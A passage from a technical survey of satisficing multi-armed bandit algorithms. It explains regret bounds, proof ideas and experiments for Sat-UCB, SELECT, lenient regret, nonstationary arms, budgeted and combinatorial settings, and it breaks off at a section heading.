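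For noisy rewards between 0 and 1 and infinitely many arms, let p be the fraction of arms within D of the best. The theorem gives a satisficing regret of order √(1/(p(1 − β))), up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems. These bounds measure the reward lost while learning, but they don't establish whether exploration ever ends. With β = 0.99, for example, total discounted regret can't exceed 100 even if the agent picks arms at random forever.

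## When exploration has to continue after all

Simple-Sat's satisficing regret stays bounded because at least one arm exceeds the threshold, the agent knows the threshold, and the arms never change. If any of these conditions fails, regret can again grow like log T or faster.

### A threshold that no arm meets

If no arm meets the threshold, as with S = 4.5 in the four-arm example, satisficing regret grows linearly whatever the agent does. An agent can still keep its standard regret low by finding arm 4, but Simple-Sat picks arms at random once all the observed averages fall below 4.5, which soon happens. Its standard regret then grows by 1.5 per round on average.

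Michel and colleagues write that an unreachable threshold gives the agent no useful information, and the Lai–Robbins argument shows why. An agent that neglects arm 3 can't rule out that the arm's mean is 4.1. Knowing that no arm reaches 4.5 doesn't help, because 4.1 is also below 4.5. An agent that wants low standard regret on all such problems therefore needs the full Lai–Robbins number of pulls.

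Usually the agent doesn't know in advance whether its threshold is reachable. Sat-UCB is designed for this situation. It gives each arm the index

average reward of arm i so far + √(2 log f(t) / n_i), with f(t) = 1 + t · (log t)²

which is the UCB1 index with a slightly larger bonus. After pulling each arm once, the agent follows one of three branches in every round:

1. If some arm's average is at least S, it pulls an arm whose average is at least S.
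2. If no average reaches S but some index does, it picks at random among the arms whose index is at least S.
3. If no index reaches S, it pulls the arm with the highest index, as UCB1 does.

Suppose S is 4.5 and the averages in the four-arm example equal the true means. The agent starts in the second branch. Arms 1, 2 and 3 drop out after a few pulls each, and by about round 70 even arm 4's index is below 4.5. From then on the agent follows UCB1.

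If μ* is above S, with h again standing for the exceeding gap and g_i for the shortfall of an arm below S, Sat-UCB satisfies

R_S(T) ≤ Σ ( g_i + 2/g_i + 7g_i/h² )

at every horizon. For S = 2.5 in the four-arm example, this is about 13.6, compared with 9.1 for Simple-Sat. If μ* is at or below S, the standard regret is at most about Σ (2/Δ_i) · log T over long horizons, which for normal rewards with variance 1 is exactly the Lai–Robbins minimum.

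The proof of the constant bound mostly follows the one for Simple-Sat, but it must also cover rounds in which the best arm's index is below S. This happens only if the arm's average is too low by more than h plus the whole bonus, and the probability of that in round t is at most 2/(h² · f(t)). Because of the extra factor (log t)² in the bonus, the terms 1/f(t) add up to about 2.5 over an endless run, whereas the terms 1/t would add up to log T.

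For an unreachable threshold, the proof is nearly the same as for UCB1. The agent pulls an inferior arm only if that arm's index is the highest or is at least S. Since S is at least μ*, that index must be close to μ* or above it in both cases, unless the best arm's index is too low. If S equals μ*, Sat-UCB guarantees only logarithmic regret, although the algorithm that Garivier and colleagues designed for a known μ* has bounded regret.

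A constant bound can be worse in practice than a logarithmic one. With S at 3.9, arm 4 exceeds the threshold by only 0.1, and Sat-UCB's bound rises to about 4,000. A rule that explores at the Lai–Robbins rate and ignores S would lose only about 51 units of standard regret in a million rounds. Sat-UCB's bound is high because arm 4 is hard to distinguish from S, even though it is easy to distinguish from arm 3. *Understanding the Gaps in Satisficing Bandits* (Rouyer, Ortner and Auer, 2024) studies an agent that doesn't know whether any arm meets its threshold. Lower bounds in the conference version show that part of the difficulty of learning with arms near the threshold is unavoidable, even when the arms are easy to tell apart. That version also gives a new algorithm that adapts almost optimally.

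Other satisficing algorithms have a similar fallback. SELECT, from *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, keeps the standard regret bound of the algorithm it is built on. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) concerns a radio transmitter that assigns beams and data rates to several users and aims for a target throughput. If no assignment reaches the target, the standard regret is of order (log T)² instead of log T, because the algorithm runs Thompson sampling in separate stretches, each with fresh priors.

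### Sat-UCB+ and the experiments with unreachable thresholds

Sat-UCB+ leaves out the random branch and pulls the arm with the highest index whenever no average reaches S. This breaks the step in the proof that matches random pulls of a bad arm with random pulls of the best one, and Michel and colleagues could not prove a constant bound without that step. An earlier version of their paper contained a proof for essentially this variant, but a reviewer found an error in it.

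The experiments tested Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ with the threshold S set just above the best arm's mean. S was 1 in the setting with 20 evenly spaced means up to 0.95, and 1.1 in the setting with means √(i/20), whose best mean is 1. Sat-UCB usually did a little worse than UCB1, mainly because it explores at random early on, but it caught up at longer horizons. Sat-UCB+ did much better than UCB1 over short horizons and about the same over longer ones.

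The two versions of UCL had the lowest regret when one arm was at 1 and nineteen were at 0, again with S at 1.1.

The choice of S made little difference to Sat-UCB, but Sat-UCB+ did better the closer S was to the best mean. With S close to 0.95 in the first setting, Sat-UCB+'s standard regret became nearly constant. Michel and colleagues explain that a good arm's average then often rises above S by chance, so the agent exploits more. But for any S strictly above μ*, the Lai–Robbins bound applies in the long run, so the regret must start to grow again.

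### Choice under an unattained target

Simon expected people to lower their aspiration level when satisfactory options were hard to find. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) examine what happens if an agent doesn't lower its level, and what it gains if it does.

Their agent uses the index of Tamatsukuri and Takahashi divided by the total number of pulls, which doesn't change which arm it picks. Write ρ_i for the share of all pulls that went to arm i. Adding S to the index, which also leaves the choice unchanged, gives

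(1 − ρ_i) · S + ρ_i · (average reward of arm i)

The agent thus behaves as if it estimated each arm's mean by mixing the threshold S with the arm's average. While the agent is not pulling an arm, that arm's share of the pulls shrinks and its estimate drifts towards S, even though the agent discards no data. In one simulation, two arms gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, and S was 0.6. The agent alternated between them for 100 rounds and then chose freely. It abandoned the worse arm, whose estimate then rose back to 0.6.

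If the arm in use has an average above S, its estimate stays above S, and an abandoned arm's estimate approaches S without passing it. If every average is below S, the estimates of unused arms drift up past that of the arm in use and the agent goes back to them, so exploration never ends. In the long run, the number of pulls n_i times the distance from S down to the arm's average is about the same for every arm. In the four-arm example with S = 4.5, arm 4 gets about 60% of the pulls, and arms 3, 2 and 1 get about 20%, 12% and 9%. The standard regret still grows linearly, by about 0.69 per round, which is less than half of Simple-Sat's loss.

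Shinriki and colleagues simulated 1,000 bandits with eight arms and rewards of 0 or 1, drawing each arm's success probability at random between 0 and 1. With the threshold fixed at 1.0, regret was indeed linear. They then let the agent lower its threshold. Let g be the arm with the highest average, a_g, and let a_j be the average of another arm j. In each round, the agent computes

τ_j = exp(−n_j · D_j) and S_j = a_g + (a_g − a_j) · τ_j / (1 − τ_j)

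where D_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0-or-1 rewards with mean a_j and with mean a_g. It uses the largest S_j as its threshold, as long as this is no higher than the original one. As evidence against the other arms builds up, each τ_j shrinks and the threshold sinks towards the leader's average.

With two arms, this makes the agent prefer the weaker one only while n_j/n_g is less than τ_j. Suppose the averages are 0.8 and 0.5. After 5 pulls of the weaker arm, τ_j is 0.33, so the agent returns to that arm once it has pulled the leader more than 15 times. After 20 pulls of the weaker arm, it returns only once it has pulled the leader more than about 1,700 times. The number of pulls of the weaker arm therefore grows roughly like log T / D_j, the Lai–Robbins rate, so lowering the threshold this way slows exploration but doesn't end it.

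In the simulations, the adjusted agent had lower regret than Sat-UCB+, whether the initial threshold was 1.0 or halfway between the best and second-best means. The result at 1.0 is less impressive because an arm's average reaches that threshold only while the arm has never failed, so Sat-UCB+ soon turns into UCB1, with a bonus about twice as wide as rewards of 0 or 1 require. Shinriki and colleagues have no guarantee for their adjustment rule, and they note that the earlier finite-regret result doesn't cover it because that result assumes a fixed threshold. They also describe the theory of Sat-UCB+ as incomplete.

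### A standard set relative to the best arm

An agent could avoid unreachable thresholds by accepting any arm within ε of the best, since the best arm always exceeds this standard by ε. Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits*, call the corresponding loss lenient regret. Pulling an arm adds no loss if its gap to the best arm, Δ_i, is at most ε. For larger gaps, the loss can be any positive function of the gap. If the loss is max{Δ_i − ε, 0}, lenient regret equals satisficing regret with S = μ* − ε. One of their examples is a restaurant recommender, since most people don't mind a slightly worse restaurant but do mind a bad one.

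The threshold μ* − ε is reachable, but the agent doesn't know its value because it doesn't know μ*. As a result, exploration must again grow logarithmically over time. Suppose the agent in the four-arm example accepts any arm whose mean is within 1.5 of the best. The threshold is then 2.5, and arm 4 meets it. But if arm 2 had a mean of 5.6 instead of 2, the threshold would be 4.1 and arm 4 would fall short. The agent can distinguish these two cases only by pulling arm 2, so it has to keep testing that arm.

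A mean of 5 for arm 2 would be harmless, since arm 4 would still be within 1.5 of it. The agent only needs to rule out means above μ* + ε, which takes less evidence than ruling out means above μ*. Merlis and Mannor prove that if lenient regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem, then for each arm more than ε below the best

E[n_i(T)] ≥ (1/D_i + o(1)) · log T

where D_i is now the smallest divergence between arm i's reward distribution and any possible distribution with a mean above μ* + ε. For normal rewards with variance 1, the same argument gives 2/(Δ_i + ε)² · log T. In the example, the lenient regret then grows at least like 0.23 log T, or about 3 units at a million rounds. This is small, and at that horizon it is well below Simple-Sat's ceiling of 9.1 for a known S of 2.5. But it has no ceiling of its own.

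Bounded rewards can be an exception. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and μ* is above 1 − ε, the lower bound no longer applies, because no arm can have a mean above μ* + ε, which is greater than 1. An arm with a mean above 1 − ε is good enough whatever the other arms are like, so the agent has a fixed threshold that it can work out from the range of the rewards.

Merlis and Mannor's algorithm, ε-TS, is a version of Thompson sampling that uses this threshold. If an arm's average is above 1 − ε, that average is its score. For any other arm, the algorithm squeezes the agent's belief about the arm's mean into the range from 0 to 1 − ε, then draws a score at random from it. The agent pulls the arm with the highest score, so arms with averages above 1 − ε always beat the rest.

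If μ* is above 1 − ε, the lenient regret of ε-TS stays below a constant. Otherwise it grows logarithmically, at no more than about four times the minimum rate. Suppose ε is 0.2 and two arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The leading terms for the number of pulls of the worse arm are:

| | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum when seeking the best arm | 36 | 72 |
| Minimum for lenient regret | 13 | 26 |
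| Upper limit for ε-TS | 24 | 48 |

If the better arm paid off with probability 0.9 instead, ε-TS would need to pull the worse arm only a bounded number of times.

Exploring less can increase standard regret. An algorithm that explores at the minimum rate for some ε explores too little for any smaller ε, including ε = 0. Merlis and Mannor saw this in simulations with ε = 0.2, averaged over 50,000 runs. With means of 0.9 and 0.85, the standard regret of ε-TS grew linearly, because in some runs the agent settled on the second arm after the first had started badly. Its lenient regret was still lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling. With a best mean of 0.5 and the same small gap, ε-TS also had lower standard regret than ordinary Thompson sampling for the first 20,000 rounds. If the agent knows that every inferior arm is more than ε below the best, ε-TS lowers standard regret too, since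 no inferior arm is then good enough to settle for.

*Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) extends lenient regret to problems where similar options have similar rewards. Its bounds are again much lower than those for standard regret.

Michel and colleagues contrast these results with their own for a fixed threshold. An agent that knows the number S can keep its satisficing regret bounded whenever μ* is above S. This holds wherever μ* lies in the range of rewards, even if S equals μ* − ε. In the four-arm example, "at least 2.5" and "within 1.5 of the best" accept the same two arms, but only the first lets the agent judge an arm without comparing it to the others.

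### Arms that change

Even with a known and reachable threshold, the agent can lose reward if the arms' means change. Suppose Simple-Sat has settled on arm 4 in the four-arm example, with S = 2.5, and after 10,000 pulls the arm's mean drops from 4 to 2. The arm's average over all pulls falls slowly, so if the other arms' averages are all below 2.5, the agent stays with arm 4 for another 30,000 rounds and loses 15,000 units.

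*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* studies how well an agent can do when the arms' mean rewards change over time. The horizon T is divided into L segments. The means are constant within each segment and change at times the agent doesn't know, and every segment has at least one arm whose mean is strictly above the threshold S. Regret can stay bounded when there is only one segment, but even one change makes logarithmic growth in T unavoidable. With two or more segments, the best achievable regret is of order L log T.

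An agent that has to detect changes must rely on recent rewards, which can be low by chance. If it reacts to every short run of low rewards, it will often leave a good arm for a bad one, but waiting for stronger evidence keeps it longer on an arm that has gone bad. Suppose the mean reward of the arm in use drops from S + Δ to S − Δ. A test with a false-alarm probability of p per round takes about log(1/p) / (2Δ²) rounds to detect the drop. Over T rounds there are about pT false alarms, so keeping them to about one requires p to be around 1/T, which makes the delay about log T / (2Δ²). With Δ = 0.5 and a million rounds, this is about 28 rounds.

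The agent doesn't face this dilemma when the means are fixed, because it can use all its past rewards. If the means can change, old rewards are no longer reliable evidence, and the agent keeps risking false alarms unless it makes its test stricter over time.

### Why no agent avoids the logarithm

The lower bound uses two arms with normal rewards and variance 1. One has a mean of S + Δ and the other S − Δ, and they trade places at every change. For any agent, some problem of this kind leads to a regret of at least order

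L · log(Δ²T/L) / Δ

In the proof for three segments, arm 1 is good except during a short window, when arm 2 is good instead. The window can start at any of n places and lasts about log n / (16Δ²) rounds. An agent with few bad pulls must pull arm 2 for most of the window and seldom at other times, so an observer could find the window from the agent's pulls. But picking out one of n places takes about log n units of information, and the rewards provide only about a quarter of that to distinguish one place from another. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to the probability of a wrong guess, the observer is wrong at least half the time. The agent therefore makes at least log n / (128Δ²) bad pulls on average. The possible windows nearly fill the horizon, so log n grows like log T.

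For larger L, the problem consists of several such blocks in a row. In the proof, the observer learns where the windows in all the other blocks were, but only after the last round, when the agent can't use this information. Each block can then be analyzed separately, and each adds its own logarithmic term.

This argument fails for two segments because the only change is then permanent. Two possible change times imply different good arms throughout the stretch between them, and if that stretch is long, the agent can easily use its rewards to tell them apart. A second proof instead works out how many bad pulls the agent must make to get its information. A reward is informative about the change only if the agent is unsure which arm is currently good, and in that case it may well be pulling the bad one. The information in one pull is at most 4Δ² times the probability that the pull is bad.

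Whatever the agent does, an observer with the complete record can pick the right change time out of n candidates with probability at least one quarter. The record must therefore contain at least ¼ · log n − log 2 units of information about the change time. The agent can get this information only from bad pulls, so their expected number grows like log n.

These proofs establish how fast regret must grow, but they give only weak lower bounds on its size. For one change and Δ = 0.5, the constants in the second proof give a lower bound of only about 0.7 units at a million rounds and 2.3 at a trillion. The theorem also concerns the worst problem for each horizon, in which the change may come late. On a fixed problem whose last change is at round τ, an agent could still keep its regret bounded by making its tests stricter over time, but the bound would grow like log τ.

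### An algorithm that watches recent rewards

The paper's matching algorithm, Nonstationary–Sat, keeps a list of rewards for each arm. It looks at the average of the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards in a list, and gives an average over w rewards a margin of error of

√( 2 · (4 log T + log K) / w )

At any time the agent either has a leader or is searching for one.

1. While searching, it pulls the arms in a fixed rotation. After each pull, it checks whether any of that arm's recent averages minus its margin is at least S. If so, the arm becomes the leader and its list starts again from empty.
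2. Once it has a leader, it pulls only that arm. After each pull, it checks whether any of the leader's recent averages plus its margin is below S. If so, it dismisses the leader, empties the list and resumes the rotation.

The short windows let the agent notice a large drop quickly, and the long ones let it notice a small drop eventually. The margin contains log T because the agent checks in every round and should rarely make an error across all these checks.

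Suppose that, in the example where arm 4 drops from 4 to 2 after 10,000 pulls, the horizon is 100,000 rounds and averages over each segment equal the true means. The agent pulls every arm 64 times before arm 4 becomes the leader. After the drop, it dismisses arm 4 within about 500 rounds, then needs about 450 more rotations to be confident in arm 3, which is only 0.5 above the threshold. Its total satisficing regret is about 1,500, compared with at least 15,000 for Simple-Sat. Without the drop, its regret would have been about 128, compared with at most 9.1 on average for Simple-Sat.

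In each segment, the regret of Nonstationary–Sat is at most of order

Σ ( 1/g_i + g_i/h² ) · log T

where the sum runs over the arms below S in that segment. Apart from constants, these are the same two terms as in Simple-Sat's bound, multiplied by log T. Even so, satisficing remains far easier than keeping up with the best arm as it changes. The paper cites regret of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, for algorithms with that goal. For five segments and a million rounds, √(LT) is about 2,200 and L log T is about 69, although the constants differ.

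### When changes do no harm

If the agent knew when the arms change, it could discard its data at each change and restart Simple-Sat. It would not need to test for changes, so it would have no false alarms, and it could use all the rewards since the last restart. Each segment would be an ordinary problem with fixed means and bounded regret, so the total regret would be of order L. The extra factor log T arises because the agent does not know when the arms change.

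Regret can also stay bounded with unknown change times if the changes are of a harmless kind. The paper gives two conditions that are sufficient together. One arm must stay strictly above S throughout, and no arm that meets the threshold may ever fall below it. Simple-Sat then has a satisficing regret of at most order

Σ G_i · (1 + 1/g_i² + 1/h²)

where G_i and g_i are the largest and smallest shortfalls of arm i while it is below S, and h is the smallest margin by which the permanently good arm exceeds S. The sum runs over all arms that are ever below S. The bound depends on neither T nor L.

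Both counting arguments for Simple-Sat still hold under these conditions. While an arm's mean is below S, all its past rewards also came from means below S, so further pulls still correct its average. The permanently good arm still ends the random rounds. If arm 2 in the four-arm example improved from 2 to 3 halfway through, the agent would lose nothing by failing to notice. But if arm 3 dropped from 3 to 2 while arm 4 stayed at 4, the second condition would fail, and an agent that had settled on arm 3 could keep losing half a unit per round for a long time even though arm 4 was still good.

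The two conditions are not necessary, and the paper leaves open exactly which kinds of change allow bounded regret. It also leaves open whether a single algorithm can achieve constant regret when the changes are harmless and regret of order L log T otherwise.

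## Very many arms, limited budgets and multi-step decisions

The constant bounds for Simple-Sat and Sat-UCB are sums with one term for each arm below S. This works for four arms or twenty, but when a shop can charge any price between $0 and $4, the sum has infinitely many terms. Neighbouring prices also bring in similar revenue, so if some prices meet the threshold and others don't, some miss it by arbitrarily small amounts and the satisficing gap is zero.

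### Arms just below the threshold

Simple-Sat can need about 1/g² pulls to reject an arm whose mean is g below S, for a total loss of about 1/g. That is about 100 pulls and a loss of 10 units when g = 0.1, and about a million pulls and a loss of 1,000 units when g = 0.001. Over a long horizon, an arm just below S can therefore cause more loss than one far below it.

Simple-Sat's random search is also a problem when there are very many arms, because the agent may try a long series of bad ones and have to rule out each one separately.

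Restricting the agent to a fixed grid of prices doesn't help in general. If the range of good prices is narrow, every price on the grid may fall outside it, and satisficing regret then grows linearly. A finer grid is less likely to miss the range, but it has more arms to rule out, some of them closer to S. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* also considers a stricter test, which accepts an arm as a candidate only if its lower confidence bound is above S. On its own, this test makes matters worse, because hardly any arm passes after only a few pulls and the agent keeps returning to random search.

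### How SELECT looks for a good arm

The paper's algorithm, SELECT, replaces the random search with an ordinary bandit algorithm that seeks the best arm. Any algorithm will do if its standard regret grows more slowly than T on every problem in the family. For finitely many arms, this could be UCB1 or Thompson sampling. SELECT works in stages (the paper calls them rounds), and each stage has three phases:

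1. The agent runs the ordinary algorithm for a set number of pulls, then draws one of these pulls at random. The arm it pulled there becomes the candidate.
2. It pulls the candidate a set number of times, whatever the rewards are.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound from the n rewards it has received since the start of the second phase, which is their average minus √(4 log n / n). As long as this bound is at least S, the agent keeps pulling the candidate and updates the bound after every reward. Once the bound is below S, the next stage begins.

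If the ordinary algorithm has regret of order √T, the first two phases of stage i each last 4^i pulls. The margin in the table is the amount the agent subtracts from the average at the end of the second phase:

| Stage | Pulls in each of the first two phases | Margin | Total pulls if every candidate so far failed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.18 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.83 | 40 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.51 | 168 |
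| 4 | 256 | 0.29 | 680 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.16 | 2,728 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.09 | 10,920 |

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best mean is 0.9 and S is 0.5. No candidate can pass in stage 1, because the margin is larger than any possible average. If the best arm's average is exactly 0.9, its lower bound is 0.07 in stage 2 and 0.39 in stage 3, so it fails both. In stage 4 its lower bound is 0.61, which is above S, and the agent keeps it.

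If the candidate in stage 4 is instead an arm with a mean of 0.49, its lower bound is about 0.20 and the agent drops it at once, having lost 2.6 units over the 256 pulls. Simple-Sat could need about 10,000 pulls to reject the same arm and would lose about 100 units.

Simple-Sat keeps an arm until the evidence suggests that it is not good enough, while SELECT drops an arm unless the evidence shows that it is good. SELECT therefore also drops some good arms, such as one with a mean of 0.51, which would fail in stage 4 just like the one at 0.49. This does little harm if the best arm is well above S, because the next search will probably find a better arm. The second phase gives good candidates a fair chance, since the ordinary algorithm may have pulled a candidate only once or twice, and any arm would fail with so few rewards.

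### Why the search ends

Because the agent draws the candidate at random from past pulls, the expected gap between the candidate's mean and the best mean equals the ordinary algorithm's average regret per pull. Total regret after t pulls is of order √t, so this average is of order 1/√t, or 1/2^i in stage i. Both the average and the margin roughly halve from one stage to the next.

Let h again be the exceeding gap, μ* − S. Once the expected distance and the margin are both small compared with h, a stage can fail in only two ways:

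- The candidate's mean is more than h/2 below the best mean. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be many times its average, this has a probability of at most 1/8.
- The candidate is at least h/2 above S but fails the test at some point because of unlucky rewards. The probability of such an error after n rewards is at most 1/n⁸, and these probabilities add up to less than 1/8 over an endless run.

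Each of these later stages therefore ends with a probability of at most 1/4.

The first phase of a stage adds regret of about 2^i, the square root of the phase's length. The second phase also adds about 2^i, because it has about 4^i pulls with an expected shortfall of 1/2^i each. In the third phase, a candidate below S survives for less than one extra pull on average. Each stage therefore adds about twice as much regret as the one before if the agent reaches it, but the agent is at most a quarter as likely to reach it. If the first of the later stages contributes 100 units to the expected regret, the following ones contribute at most about 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, so the sum stays finite.

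For K arms, this gives a satisficing regret of at most order

min{ K/h, √(KT) }

up to logarithmic factors. The first term doesn't depend on T, and neither term contains the satisficing gap. The second term protects the agent at short horizons and when h is tiny. If S equals μ*, only the second term applies, and every candidate fails sooner or later.

The bound for a continuum of arms depends on how the means vary. If they form a concave function, with a single hill, the constant is again of order 1/h, times a factor that grows with the number of dimensions. If the agent knows only that the mean changes by at most L per unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition), the constant for d dimensions is of order L^d/h^(d+1). Halving the exceeding gap h then multiplies this constant by 4 in one dimension and by 8 in two.

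With a continuum of arms, a bound on satisficing regret no longer bounds the expected number of bad pulls, because a bad arm can be only slightly below the threshold S. For SELECT, that number is still bounded, although the theorem covers only regret. Bounding the probability of failure by 1/4 would not be enough to show this, since the stages quadruple in length. But the bound on that probability roughly halves with each stage, which makes the expected length of the whole search finite. If h is positive, the agent settles on an arm above S with probability one.

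### What no algorithm can avoid

The extended version of *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* shows that the dependence on h is close to the best possible. In the proof for K arms, one arm has a mean of 1/2 + 2h, the others have a mean of 1/2, and the threshold S is 1/2 + h. Finding the good arm takes about K/h² pulls, and each pull of another arm adds h to the regret. So every algorithm has regret of order K/h on at least one such problem, if h is below 1/20 and T is at least K/h².

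The lower-bound proof for Lipschitz bandits uses a mean reward that is 1/2 everywhere except at a narrow peak hidden in one of about (L/(4h))^d cells. With L = 5 and h = 0.04 in two dimensions, there are 961 cells. Although the agent can pull any point in the square, it has to search these cells much as it would search 961 separate arms. The resulting lower bound is of order L^d/h^(d+1), which matches SELECT's upper bound up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with L = 5 and 500,000 rounds, SELECT's regret grew exponentially as the number of dimensions rose from one to seven.

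In the proof for K arms, the satisficing gap and the exceeding gap both equal h. An agent can do better if the satisficing gap is wide. SELECT-BoBW ("best of both worlds"), a version for finitely many arms, adds a second test during the second phase. It drops a candidate as soon as the candidate's upper confidence bound falls below S, so a clearly bad candidate doesn't get all of its 4^i pulls. With satisficing gap g and exceeding gap h, the regret is at most of order min{K/g, K/h}, up to logarithmic factors.

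Consider four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With S at 0.78, h is 0.02 and g is 0.18, so K/h is 200 and K/g is about 22. With S at 0.62, K/h is about 22 and K/g is 200. The bound for Sat-UCB by Michel and colleagues has a term that can be of order K/h², which is 10,000 when S is 0.78.

If no arm meets S, SELECT's standard regret is at most that of the ordinary algorithm, up to logarithmic factors. For K arms, the theorem gives a regret bound of √(KT), up to the same factors, which is weaker than Sat-UCB's logarithmic guarantee. The difference is smaller on a fixed problem. With UCB1 as the ordinary algorithm, the first two phases of stage i each add regret proportional to i, and there are about log T stages, so the total is of order (log T)².

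### Experiments, including avocado prices

The first experiment used the same four arms with S at 0.7, horizons of up to 7,000 rounds and 5,000 repetitions. SELECT's satisficing regret barely rose beyond a horizon of 2,500 rounds, whether it used UCB or Thompson sampling for the search. Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ levelled off at about the same point. The algorithm that Garivier and colleagues designed for a known best mean, run with S in place of μ*, levelled off at about 6,000 rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling and Russo and Van Roy's satisficing version did not level off. SELECT with Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, and SELECT with UCB did slightly worse than Sat-UCB+.

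The experiment tested SELECT-BoBW with a further change, the reuse of rewards from earlier stages. This probably matters a great deal. The best arm has a mean of 0.8 and needs a margin of at most 0.1 to pass. In the plain version, the margin first becomes that small at the end of stage 6's second phase, in round 10,920, which is later than the longest horizon in the experiment.

A second test with these arms fixed the horizon at 10,000 and varied the threshold S from 0.62 to 0.78. SELECT-BoBW with Thompson sampling had the lowest regret at most thresholds, except at 0.78, where Garivier and colleagues' algorithm did better. For thresholds below 0.67, the regret of Garivier and colleagues' algorithm had not levelled off after 20,000 rounds.

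SELECT's advantage was clearer with a continuum of arms. In one problem, the means were 1 − 16(x − 0.25)² for x between 0 and 1, and the threshold S was 0.3. In another, the arms were points in a square, their means had a single peak, and about 6% of them met a threshold of 0.5. In both problems, SELECT's regret was stable for horizons above 500 rounds, while the regret of the ordinary algorithm, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ kept growing as the horizon increased to 5,000. The two Sat-UCB algorithms worked on a grid that became finer as the horizon grew.

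The pricing experiment used real data on organic avocados in New York. Over 52 weeks in 2015, average prices ranged from $1.65 to $2.34 and weekly sales from 9,205 to 25,675. A straight line fitted to these data gives an expected demand of 32,724 − 7,678p at a price of p dollars, with a standard deviation of 4,100. The agent could charge anything from $0 to $4. After rescaling, the threshold corresponded to expected revenue of $32,800 a week, about 6% below the maximum of $34,900.

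SELECT searched with LinUCB, an algorithm that takes advantage of the linear demand. Its satisficing regret levelled off after about 3,000 rounds and was lower than that of LinUCB alone, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+, whose regret had not levelled off by round 8,000. When the threshold was unreachable, SELECT had slightly lower standard regret than LinUCB and much lower regret than Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+.

The comparison with Sat-UCB is not quite fair, since Sat-UCB treated the prices on its grid as unrelated arms, so it could not use the shape of the demand curve. The example is also easier than it looks because, according to the fitted line, every price between about $1.61 and $2.65 meets the threshold, including all the weekly averages the sellers actually charged. The agent has to search only because it starts without the sellers' experience. At one price a week, 3,000 rounds would take nearly 58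 years.

### Limited budgets

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) extends SELECT to agents with limited resources. Each pull uses a random amount of one or more resources, such as stock or computing time. The agent has a fixed budget of each resource for the whole horizon, and the budgets grow in proportion to T. When any resource runs out, the agent can only pull a null arm, which uses no resources and gives no reward.

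The agent now chooses a lottery over arms in each round, and satisficing regret compares the lottery's mean with S, because the best use of a budget is often a mixture of arms. Suppose the only arm besides the null arm always gives a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of a budget of T/2, and S is 1/4. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two arms has a mean of 1/2 in every round, so it has no satisficing regret while the budget lasts. An agent that alternates between them collects the same total reward and has zero standard regret, but its mean falls 1/4 short of S in every second round, which gives a satisficing regret of T/8.

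With budgets, low standard regret thus no longer implies low satisficing regret. SELECT would also go wrong if it drew its candidate from the choices of an algorithm that alternates between two options, one that earns nothing and one that uses up the budget too fast. The new algorithm, SELECTwK, instead uses the average of all the lotteries that the ordinary algorithm chose in a stage as its candidate. It mixes in a little of the null arm to lower consumption, and it drops the candidate if the reward looks too low or the consumption too high.

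Even a good lottery can run out of resources by bad luck. In the coin-toss example with 10,000 rounds, the budget of 5,000 units runs out early in about half of all runs. Averaged over all runs, about 40 rounds remain at that point, which adds about 10 units of satisficing regret, and this loss grows like √T. To prevent it, SELECTwK sets part of the budget aside at the start, in the simplest case

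10 · √( T · log(2T²) )

This is about 53,000 of the 500,000 units for a million rounds. It would exceed the whole budget for fewer than about 7,400 rounds, so the formula is useful only for long horizons.

S now counts as reachable if some lottery has a mean of at least S and an expected consumption per round of at most the budget divided by T. The exceeding gap h is the amount by which the mean of the best lottery within that limit exceeds S. If h is positive, the satisficing regret of SELECTwK has an upper bound that doesn't depend on T. When the ordinary algorithm has standard regret of order √T, this bound is of order 1/h², up to logarithmic factors. It improves to 1/h if the algorithm also avoids large shortfalls in single rounds, which rules out behaviour like the alternation above. Feng and colleagues show that several existing algorithms meet this stronger condition. If S is not reachable,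 the standard regret of SELECTwK is again close to that of the ordinary algorithm.

### Combinations of arms

A radio network must choose a beam and a data rate for every user at once. With 4 users, 2 stations, 8 beams per station and 4 rates, there are 64 options per user and up to 64⁴ assignments, or nearly 17 million. An agent that treated each assignment as a separate arm could not try them all. But the stations receive feedback after each transmission on whether each user got the data, so the agent can keep records for the 256 combinations of user, beam and rate and use them to judge assignments it has never tried.

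The algorithm in *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* first finds the assignment with the highest average throughput according to lower confidence bounds, and uses it if this value reaches S. Otherwise it repeats the check with plain averages. If that check fails too, it runs Thompson sampling for 2 rounds before checking again, then for 4, then 8 and so on. As in SELECT, each search is longer than the last, but the probability that the agent needs another one falls rapidly.

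The theorem assumes that the threshold S is reachable, which here means that the best assignment's average throughput exceeds S. It also assumes that only one assignment is best and that transmissions succeed or fail independently, with fixed probabilities. Under these assumptions, satisficing regret stays below a constant that does not depend on T.

This constant can be very large. One of its terms is S times the number of combinations times π²/6. For 256 combinations, that is as much as the agent would lose in 421 rounds with no throughput. The part for Thompson sampling can grow exponentially with the number of users. In simulations, the version covered by the theorem had lower satisficing regret than ordinary Thompson sampling at most reachable targets. A variant that keeps what it has learned from one search to the next did better at all of them, but it has no such guarantee.

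### Decisions with lasting effects

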